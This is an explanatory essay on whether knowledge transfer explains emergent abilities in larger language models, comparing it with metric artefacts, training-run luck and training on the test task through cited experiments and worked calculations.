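# Knowledge transfer as a source of unexpected abilities in larger language models

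## What the hypothesis says and what competes with it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by predicting the next word across enormous collections of writing. Developers have repeatedly found that a larger model can do things its smaller predecessors could not, and researchers disagree about why. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), a paper from Stanford University, argued that abilities seem to appear suddenly because of the metric researchers choose for scoring the answers. Quanta Magazine reported objections from several scientists in its February 2024 article *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic thought that some jumps remain even under finer scoring. Xia "Ben" Hu, a computer scientist at Rice University,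 said the next, larger models would inevitably "borrow knowledge from other tasks and other models".

Hu made a remark to a reporter rather than setting out a theory, and the article gives no mechanism, no example of a borrowed ability and no model size at which borrowing should begin. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* (2023), a survey from his own research group, had called the explanation of such abilities an open problem. It mentioned two possible explanations but not borrowing. One was that a task may have several key steps, so a model fails until it is large enough to handle all of them, and the other was coarse scoring.

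The remark is also hard to refute as it stands. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, object to predictions that larger models will gain new abilities when the forecaster does not say which abilities will appear or when. No observation could count against such a forecast. Hu's "inevitably" has the same weakness, but a related claim can be tested if it names an ability that large models have and small ones lack, and a source for that ability, which may be another task or the output of another model. If the ability came from that source, it should weaken markedly or disappear when developers retrain the large model without the source and change nothing else. If the ability survives intact, that source does not explain it.

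### Training, loss and scale

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability, and repeats this over all the training text. Nobody enters facts or grammar by hand. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that programmers specify how the network learns and have to discover afterwards what it can do.

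The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is 0.69 when that probability is one half and about 0.11 when it is nine tenths. Developers check the loss on text they kept out of training, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising. The loss on such text falls smoothly as models grow. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe the relation as a power law, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 in early work across language, vision and audio. At those values, ten times the computation cuts the loss by between 15% and 55%.

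Scale covers the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computation used in training. These tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critical review of common claims about language models, compare Google's BERT of 2018, which learned from roughly 3.3 billion tokens, with Google's PaLM of 2022, which had 780 billion tokens and far more parameters. When PaLM does something that BERT could not, the reason may be its size or the extra text. The problem is often smaller within a single family of models, because many developers use the same number of training examples for every size. But this gives the small models much the same chance to learn from other tasks, so anyone who credits transfer has to explain why only the large ones benefited.

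After this main phase, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of data. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) describes the typical data as instructions paired with the desired responses, which make a model better at doing what users ask. Researchers then compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. BIG-bench, which figures in much of the dispute, has 204 tasks from 450 researchers. In many of these tests, the input contains a few solved examples and a new question of the same kind, which the model must answer with no change to its parameters.

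### What makes an ability emergent

Most researchers use the definition of emergence from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of performance against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance.

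Three-digit addition is the usual example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% for a model with six billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. A line drawn through the results for the two smaller models would have missed the third by a wide margin.

CSET notes that Wei and colleagues' one-sentence definition leaves out suddenness, although they clearly did not mean to include abilities that grow gradually. The omission matters here because a professional athlete also has abilities that a small child lacks, and that difference is not mysterious.

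The threshold for an ability is also not fixed. Wei and colleagues expect better training data to lower it, and they describe a case in which observers gave up on an ability too early. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the design of the network. PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested. The possible effect of data is more relevant to transfer, because if the mix of training text changes the threshold, some of that text may be supplying what the ability requires.

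### Two senses of "unexpected"

People who call an ability unexpected may mean that performance jumps as models get larger, or that nobody trained the model for it. Krakauer and colleagues found that researchers use both meanings, often without distinguishing them.

An ability can jump suddenly as models grow even when researchers trained for it. Wei and colleagues list eight-digit addition among their emergent abilities, in a version where researchers had fine-tuned the models to write out the intermediate steps. This technique helped only in models with about 40 million parameters or more. An ability that nobody aimed for could also improve a little with every increase in size.

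The metric explanation addresses only the jump. Even if finer scoring shows that the model improved gradually, we still need to explain how it learned to add. Transfer is a possible explanation, and it can occur even where the curve is perfectly smooth. Hu's remark is therefore only a partial reply to the Stanford group, because borrowing from other tasks would explain how a model gained an ability without training for it, but not, by itself, why the ability should appear suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents that suddenness as contested.

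Whether models have abilities that nobody trained them for is not fully settled. Rogers and Luccioni disputed the idea a year before Quanta Magazine wrote that "no one is disputing" it. They distinguished a stronger version, in which the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the ability, from a weaker one, in which the data did contain such material but the developers were unaware of it. ChatGPT's plausible-looking chess moves are an example of the weaker version, since the web has many records of chess games. They knew of no evidence for the stronger version, because nobody had a method for relating a given output to everything relevant in the training text.

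Their objection is serious, and it puts the burden of proof in the right place. But an ability can have a basis in the data even if the model never practised it directly. Nolfi describes how such a skill can arise. A model is better at predicting what a character in a story will say next if it keeps track of what the character wants and which events the character knows about. Training to predict text therefore rewards some skill at working out mental states, though no one set that as an exercise. Transfer is a narrower claim than Nolfi's because it requires identifying the text that supplied the skill.

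### Transfer as a comparison

Rogers and Luccioni define large language models partly by transfer, meaning that people use the models on the assumption that what they encode will be useful for other tasks. Every use of a chatbot involves transfer in this loose sense, so Hu's prediction is automatically true. A claim that transfer produced a particular ability needs a measurement to support it.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, supply one from research on image recognition. Call the training method A, the data from the source task S, the data from the target task T, and the expected error on the target task R. Transfer is then the error without the source minus the error with it:

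R(A(∅, T)) − R(A(S, T))

The symbol ∅ stands for an empty source. A positive result means that the source task helped. A negative result is negative transfer, which Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, describe as a long-standing problem in the field. (Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, because harm was what they wanted to measure.)

Both errors have to be measured with the same method A, because otherwise the difference between them may come from the method rather than the source data. For language models, this means the same number of parameters, the same design and the same training procedure. If a large model was trained on computer code and a small one was not, subtracting their scores cannot isolate the effect of the code, because the models also differ in size.

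Wang and colleagues also show that transfer depends on how much target data the model already has. A model with none performs close to guessing, so a source task can hardly make it worse. When the model has plenty, even a slightly different source may do harm. The amount of transfer from code to arithmetic, for example, therefore depends on the model and the arithmetic data it was trained on, which outsiders rarely know for commercial models.

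Language models formally have only one task in their main training, which is to predict the next token. In practice, a source task has to mean a kind of text that developers can leave out, such as program code or French prose. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* reports that BLOOM, a multilingual model, translates well from Galician although its training data did not include the language, and suggests that related languages helped. That is a reasonable guess, and it illustrates Hu's idea well. To measure how much those languages helped, someone would have to train the same model without the other Romance languages and see how much worse the translations became.

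Testing whether transfer explains an emergent ability also requires comparing models of different sizes. In an invented example, a small model scores 2% on a task whether or not its training included the source, while a large model scores 60% with the source and 10% without it. Transfer then accounts for 50 points of the large model's 58-point lead, and the other 8 remain without the source. If the large model had instead scored 55% without the source, transfer would account for only 5 points, and most of the ability would still be unexplained. Both conclusions hold whether scores rise suddenly or gradually across intermediate sizes.

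### The competing explanations

Two of the other explanations, the metric and luck, concern how an ability appears on a graph. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a model of a given size acquires an ability can depend on the random values its parameters start from. Most comparisons have only one model at each size, so a lucky run can look like an effect of scale.

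The remaining explanations concern where the ability came from. The model may have trained on material of the same kind as the test, it may have drawn on other tasks, or it may have learned from text that another model wrote. The last is common practice, and by the spring of 2023 developers had already trained other language models on output from OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Which check would tell |
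|---|---|---|
| Choice of metric | The same answers, scored with partial credit, improve smoothly with size. With enough test questions, small models turn out to be above chance. | Rescore the existing answers with a continuous metric and enlarge the test. |
| Luck of the training run | Models of one size that differ only in their random starting values split into some that have the ability and some that lack it. Larger models succeed in a greater share of runs. | Train several copies at each size from different starting values. |
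| Direct training on the task | Scores follow the amount of test-like material in the training data. Differences between models shrink once all have had the same practice. | Search the training data for such material; give every model the same fine-tuning on the task before comparing. |
| Transfer from other tasks | Without the source task the ability weakens, even though the amount of target-task material stays the same. If transfer explains emergence, large models lose more than small ones. | Train the same model with and without the source task, at several sizes. |
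| Inheritance from other models | A model that learns from the output of a capable teacher gains the ability; an identical model without that output does not. | Train the same student with and without the teacher's output, and with teachers that lack the ability. |

Several rows can be true of the same ability. A source task might raise the share of training runs that succeed, and an investigator who compares only one run with the source task to one without it could easily mistake luck for transfer, or miss transfer that is there. Whether training counts as direct or as transfer depends on how the target task is defined. Worked sums are a source task for someone testing word problems but direct training for someone testing arithmetic, so an investigator has to define the target task before looking at the results. Inheritance overlaps with both direct training and transfer, because a teacher's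 output may contain solutions to the target task or other material from which the student generalises. Either way, the student's ability can be traced to the teacher, and how the teacher acquired it remains to be explained.

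## Checking the metric and the luck of the training run

It makes sense to check the metric first, because this takes little work when the models' answers are already available. Checking for luck takes a lot of compute, because it requires training the same model several times.

### How exact scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues start from the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss on a token is ℓ, the model gave the correct token a probability of p = e^(−ℓ), so p rises smoothly too. Many benchmarks, however, score answers by exact match: an answer earns a point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. Suppose the correct answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, regardless of how it did on the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then

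p × p × … × p = p^L

Here is the result for three imaginary models, each better than the last, on answers of five tokens:

| Probability of getting each token right (p) | Answers wholly right (p^5) | Average number of wrong tokens, 5 × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

From each model to the next, p rises by the same amount and the number of wrong tokens falls by exactly one, but the exact-match score gains 14 points at the first step and 42 at the second. Longer answers exaggerate the difference. With 20 tokens, the same models would score about 0.0001%, 0.08% and 12%, and the first two would seem to have no ability.

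Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the errors are not really independent. One forgotten carry can make several digits of a sum wrong, and when errors cluster like this, whole answers are right more often than the formula predicts. The formula gives the general shape of the curve rather than exact scores. The same multiplication applies when a problem needs several different skills, any of which may fail.

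Small tests add to the illusion. A model with p = 0.3 gets about 0.24% of five-token answers completely right. It will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions and seem unable to do the task, although it would get about 24 right on a test of 10,000.

### What happened when researchers rescored the answers

The Stanford group tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. When the researchers scored answers by exact match, performance jumped with model size if the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, performance improved steadily. When they generated more test questions, every model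 scored above chance even by exact match, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

This is good evidence that exact match exaggerated the jump, but weaker evidence that nothing sudden happened. The largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next one down, and the four data points cannot show what happens between those two sizes.

For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to work from published results. They used a score from the BIG-bench project that divides the total change along a curve by the size of a typical step, so that a curve with one large leap scores high. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of emergence. They also used a list of emergent abilities compiled by hand by Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper that defined the term. More than 92% of the abilities on it appeared under just two metrics, exact match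 and multiple-choice grade, which awards a point if the model gives the right option the highest probability. BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, and the other metrics did not show the jumps. This is evidence against the objection that the tasks themselves are responsible because benchmark designers use these two metrics for the hardest ones.

The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. BIG-bench has results for roughly 220 tasks, 40 metrics and ten model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure is closer to a million), and a few would probably show a jump by chance.

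Finally, the group deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), vision researchers do not normally use such harsh metrics. The group trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored one image at a time, but seemed to improve suddenly when they had to classify several in a row without a mistake.

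These results show that a metric can create a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that metrics create every jump, and they wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities.

### Running the check on a particular ability

The procedure follows from their experiments:

1. Keep the models' existing answers. New prompts or easier questions would introduce a second difference.
2. Score the answers again with partial credit. For written answers, count the wrong tokens. For multiple choice, use the probability that the model gave to the right option compared with the other options.
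3. Work out what pure guessing would score under the new metric, and mark it on the graph.
4. Add questions of the same kind until even a weak model should get a fair number right.
5. Plot both the old and the new scores against size.

If the new curve rises steadily from the smallest model, the metric or the small test made the ability look sudden. If the curve stays at the level of guessing and then rises, the jump needs another explanation. The check requires the models' full answers and often their probabilities. In 2023 the Stanford group could not run it on PaLM, the Google model behind some of the best-known cases, because the model was private.

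### Three objections

Quanta Magazine reported Wei's objection to the 2023 paper, which was that only the right answer matters for abilities like arithmetic. This is fair from a user's point of view, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want. But partial credit is useful for investigating transfer. If it shows that small models are already making progress, researchers can add and remove training data on those models, which takes much less compute than doing so on large ones. In his blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei also finds these abilities notable because the people who train the model never specify them, a reason that doesn't depend on how the abilities are scored.

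Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable. The formula partly answers her objection, because someone who knows how p grows and how long the answers are can roughly forecast the exact-match score. Multiple-choice scores cannot be forecast this way, and later work by some of the same researchers supports her on this point.

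*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it traces the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score. The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. The next step keeps only the answer options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The last step checks whether the correct option has the highest probability.

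Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose it gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them has the entire remaining 0.6. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of every wrong option as well, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that these could differ by several orders of magnitude for the same probability on the right one. In a benchmark of school science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation on about 90% of questions. When the calculation included only the available options, this was true of only about 40%, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the relation further.

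These fluctuations also do not cancel out over a whole benchmark. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right one. Continuous metrics did not restore predictability if they took the wrong options into account. So a multiple-choice score can be hard to forecast even when the model's underlying probabilities change smoothly, and an unexpected rise in such a score is poor evidence of knowledge transfer.

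The third objection, from Tamkin, was that some jumps remain under finer scoring, including in cases where the model has to predict only one step. These cases are a demanding test of the metric explanation because, with L = 1, there are no per-step probabilities to multiply together. Later experiments give his objection some support.

### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For the three main models, they also tested checkpoints, copies saved at intervals during training.

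Models with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. (A loss of 2.2 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 11%, as a geometric average.) Two of these four benchmarks consisted of exam questions, one in English (MMLU) and one in Chinese, and the other two consisted of mathematical word problems.

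To test the metric explanation, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model assigns to the options and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better. The threshold remained with both metrics.

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to make jumps disappear in Google's LaMDA models, but Du and colleagues think they misinterpreted the score. If a question has four options, each equally often correct, a model that ignores the question and always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, which is half as much, even though it also ignores the question. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores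 below 0.75 as evidence of ability. When they applied the equivalent baselines to the LaMDA results, only the largest model beat guessing. They had to assume that the 2023 graphs showed scores divided by the number of options, so this reinterpretation is less secure than their own experiment. Their general point about guessing is still sound, and it is the reason for step 3 in the procedure above.

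Scores were flat up to the threshold and then rose gradually, so a model can improve on other text without improving on a particular test. Du and colleagues applied continuous metrics only to the exam questions. They scored the word problems by exact match alone, even though these have long worked solutions, where p^L should matter most. The threshold of 2.2 is specific to one set of training text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so an investigator cannot apply it to another developer's models.

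The most useful finding for transfer is that size had no separate effect once the loss was the same. A smaller model trained on enough text could match a larger one. But because every model learned from the same mixture, the experiment cannot show which text mattered. A model with a loss below 2.2 might be benefiting from other subjects, or it might have had enough practice with exam questions.

### Identical models with different luck

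In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured how much luck matters. For each size of a small network, they trained 200 copies to add numbers and 250 to count. Copies of the same size trained on the same task differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training examples. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, with hints marking each digit's position, and then tested on 40-digit numbers.

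At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not, so the curve from small to large models depended on the seed. On the counting task, the curve had a sudden jump with one seed and was almost a straight line with another, although the data and training settings were the same. Across all the copies, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful copies rose much more gradually.

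The only real threshold was in depth. No single-layer copy could add the longer numbers, however wide the network, and successful copies appeared abruptly at three layers. But most copies succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so someone who trained one model at each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a finer metric that changes continuously as the model improves, and the scores still formed two clusters. The metric and luck are therefore separate explanations, and ruling out one does not rule out the other.

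Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers took two smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained 80 versions of each model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0%, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above 25%. Here too, the smaller model's loss on the questions formed two clusters.

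This experiment comes closer to real language models, but most of each network shared the same original training, so the results may understate how much independently trained models differ. The ability was also modest, since the two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format. Versions near 0% were failing to give a valid option.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to transfer. Small networks learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" All the example questions fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shallow rule about word order, but other sentences in the training text favoured one rule or the other. When 10% of these other sentences favoured the grammatical rule, some of the 80 copies of the network applied it to most or all of the test sentences and others never did. Increasing that share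 made copies more likely to learn the grammatical rule, but even at 100% some learned the shallow one.

Testing transfer with a single pair of models can give a misleading result by chance. If a source task has no effect and half of all training runs succeed anyway, one run with the source task and one without will show a false benefit a quarter of the time and false harm another quarter. The remedy is to train several copies with the source task and several without, then compare how many succeed.

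### What changes inside the model

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the cause of this randomness in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten sets of starting values for each. One task was to continue a repeated string, such as predicting 9 after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. Others included continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

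All ten copies succeeded on the repeated-string task at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Among the smaller models, some copies succeeded and others still failed when training ended after 143,000 steps. The successful copies learned the task at widely different points in training, although larger models learned it earlier on average. Most copies still failed the harder task about the two people at around 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2.

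In the training runs the researchers plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. This metric is continuous and covers a single token, so p^L cannot explain the jump. But each test used only one example, and the jump came at different times for different examples of the same task, so an average over many of them could still look gradual.

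The sudden jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier token when the model makes a prediction. A head's weights on the earlier tokens are called its attention pattern, and the pattern is sparse if only a few of those tokens matter. Before the jump, two heads important to the repetition task spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, both patterns were sparse, with one head concentrating on the previous token and the other on the token to copy.

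To test whether these patterns caused the ability, the researchers recorded them on an example at the checkpoint just after the ability appeared. They then ran the previous checkpoint on the same example, replaced one head's attention pattern at a time with the later one, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

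This is causal evidence, with some limits. The researchers chose the heads for their effect on the same example, so the selection partly explains a large combined effect. As a check, they compared the important heads for different examples of the copying task in the 410-million-parameter models and found nearly five times as much overlap as expected by chance. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were elementary, so the result may not apply to tasks such as writing software.

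Artificial tasks helped explain why the patterns are hard to find. In one, each digit of the output depended on a small, fixed selection of digits in the input. Networks made no progress for long periods and then learned one part of the output at a time. Longer inputs made the task much harder, and some networks had learned nothing after 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the correct digits, the same networks learned almost immediately. Adding heads also helped, perhaps because each head searches for a pattern separately. If so, this would be one reason larger models acquire abilities sooner, and it does not involve knowledge from other tasks.

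Transfer may have helped in a small experiment in the same paper. Baherwani and colleagues trained models of 160 million parameters on artificial sequences, either nested brackets or patterns generated by simple rules, before training them on ordinary text. These models tended to learn to repeat material from their input earlier than models without this preparation, even after counting the extra training. They showed no consistent benefit in continuing numbered lists. Baherwani and colleagues rightly treat the result as preliminary, because they used only four sets of starting values and results varied widely between them.

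### What is left to explain

Rescoring can remove a jump, and repeated training can show that the jump came from comparing a lucky model with an unlucky one. Neither check shows where the improvement came from. In the worked example, the formula explains why the exact-match score rises steeply between p = 0.7 and p = 0.9, but not why the larger model gets more tokens right. Likewise, if two copies out of ten succeed at one size and nine at the next, luck explains why a particular copy failed, but the higher success rate at the larger size still needs an explanation.

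Even a jump that passes both checks is not evidence for transfer. The rise in the finer score, or in the share of successful runs, still needs an explanation. The simplest is direct practice on the task, since some apparent jumps disappear once every model has had the same fine-tuning on it.

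## Checking whether the model was trained on the task itself

If a model's training data contains a benchmark's questions or answers, which is called contamination, a high score may come from memory. Training on the test task is harder to spot. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses this term for developers using their knowledge of a benchmark to shape training without including the benchmark's questions.

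Some developers openly train their models for the test tasks. The makers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instruction data in the main training text, and the makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look more like questions and answers. Google and Meta did it indirectly, choosing the mixtures of text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing how alternatives performed on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider these practices misconduct, and they doubt that anyone could prevent them.

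Developers usually guard against contamination by deleting benchmark questions from the training text or by testing the model on questions written after its training ended. With either method, the model may still have been trained on thousands of similar questions, and its ability would then come from direct training rather than transfer.

### Giving every model the same practice

Measuring how much practice each model has had requires its training data, which most developers don't release. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave all the models the same extra practice and looked at which differences remained.

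They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Base models are those that developers have not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions. They estimated each model's training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this rule, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The two main benchmarks were MMLU, the collection of exam questions from the previous section, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that take several steps to solve.

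The researchers divided the models into older and newer groups at November 2023, because around then developers began to mention practices in their technical reports that may amount to training on the test task. Moving the date by a few months made little difference. At equal computation, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher than the older ones on MMLU and about 19 points higher on GSM8K.

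They then fine-tuned every model on the same material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the gap between older and newer models was about half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from chance. Some older models rose more than ten points from the level of guessing, while newer models gained little, as one would expect if they had already been trained on similar questions.

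The estimates of the gap come from a regression, a formula fitted to all the models at once:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is its training computation and r is the score from guessing. The first term is zero below the threshold c, where the ability emerges, and above it accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of computation at a rate of α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones with the same training computation. ε is random noise. Before the extra training, θ was 0.073 for MMLU and 0.191 for GSM8K, and afterwards it was 0.005 for both. The formula accounted for more than 90% of the variation in accuracy each time.

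Using one θ for all models is a simplification because it adds the same lead at every scale. The formula would miss a lead that grew with size or a threshold that differed between the two groups. The date is also only a proxy for training on the task, since newer models differ from older ones in other ways.

A second experiment addresses part of this problem. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger older models with a single pass through the practice material and left the originals unchanged. The copies then outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. After both groups received further practice, the difference shrank to 0.6 points. Practice can therefore produce a gap of the observed size, and more practice can close it. This does not prove that the newer models gained their lead in the same way, and practice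 on 600,000 mathematics problems might also hide a real advantage from the main training.

The extra practice also changed comparisons between developers. Before it, Pythia models of every size scored no better than guessing, while Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models were well ahead of both Pythia and Meta's Llama 2. Afterward, the three families followed almost the same curve. Someone looking only at the original scores would have concluded that making Pythia larger had no benefit.

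Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data, rather than new algorithms, may account for most of the yearly gain in what developers get from a given amount of computation. If so, some of that data is probably practice for tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score at each level of computation and found that giving every model the same practice cut the apparent progress since November 2023 to about a sixth.

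### Multiple choice as a separate skill

The reformatting test gives stronger evidence about what the newer models had learned. It uses ARC, a set of school questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both of which offer four possible answers. The public leaderboard that the researchers followed uses cloze evaluation, which takes each answer separately, calculates the probability the model assigns to it as a continuation of the question, and selects the most probable one. MMLU's usual format instead shows the model all four options together and asks it to pick one.

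Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote ARC and HellaSwag in MMLU's format and also tested MMLU in the cloze format. The table gives the size of the gap between newer and older models, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. The questions are the same in both formats, so if the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have had an advantage in both. A leaked copy of MMLU that included the answer options might help only in the multiple-choice format, but that is a less likely explanation for ARC and HellaSwag, which the researchers had reformatted themselves. Contamination is therefore a poor explanation for the newer models' lead, since they were better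 at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

Part of a sudden rise in MMLU scores may only show that the model has learned to handle the multiple-choice format. Small models are especially prone to choosing option A whatever the question. Anyone investigating transfer could mistake the whole rise for new knowledge of many subjects and look for other tasks that supplied it.

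Training on the practice material for MMLU also closed the gap on ARC and HellaSwag. This counts as transfer if the target task is answering ARC questions and the practice material contained none of them. If the target task is answering multiple-choice questions in general, it is direct training, because the models mostly carried over a way of answering such questions.

### Practice moves the threshold

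Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tested how practice affects emergence. They fine-tuned only the older models, tested them at intervals and refitted the threshold c each time. Without practice, scores on MMLU rose above the level of guessing at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The threshold fell to 5.6 × 10²¹ after 6,400 practice examples, 1.1 × 10²¹ after 16,000 and 5.6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000. The last figure is close to the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and about 23 times lower than the threshold without practice.

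A straight line with no threshold also fitted the scores better as the models trained on more task examples, explaining 63% of the variation at first and 95% after 64,000 examples. GSM8K showed a similar pattern. The researchers had not changed the metric, and using the Brier score did not remove the jump on MMLU in their models or in those of Du and colleagues.

In the preprint, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) wrote that emergent behaviour would "largely vanish" after the adjustment, but in the published abstract they wrote that it disappears gradually. The later, more cautious wording fits the evidence better. Practice moved the threshold down towards the smallest models in the sample, and a study of even smaller models might find a jump there.

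Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used the same effect to make forecasts. They worked with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and plotted scores against loss rather than computation. Fine-tuned models still had a threshold, but weaker models reached it, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. As in Du and colleagues' experiment, size made no difference once the loss was the same. The forecast takes three steps:

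1. Fine-tune several checkpoints of a weak model on different amounts of task data, D, and test them all.
2. Fit a curve that stays flat until the loss L falls to a threshold E and then rises: score = a × max(0, E − L) + b. Let the threshold depend on the amount of data, as E = k × (log D)^p + m.
3. Set D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

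Snell and colleagues fitted the curve using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which scored at or near chance, and checked the forecast against the larger models. On four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. The method could forecast up to 4.3 times further ahead in computation on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about twice as far on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which test common sense and grammar. The researchers also predicted that Meta's Llama 2 would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction because the largest Llama 2 has only 70 billion parameters.

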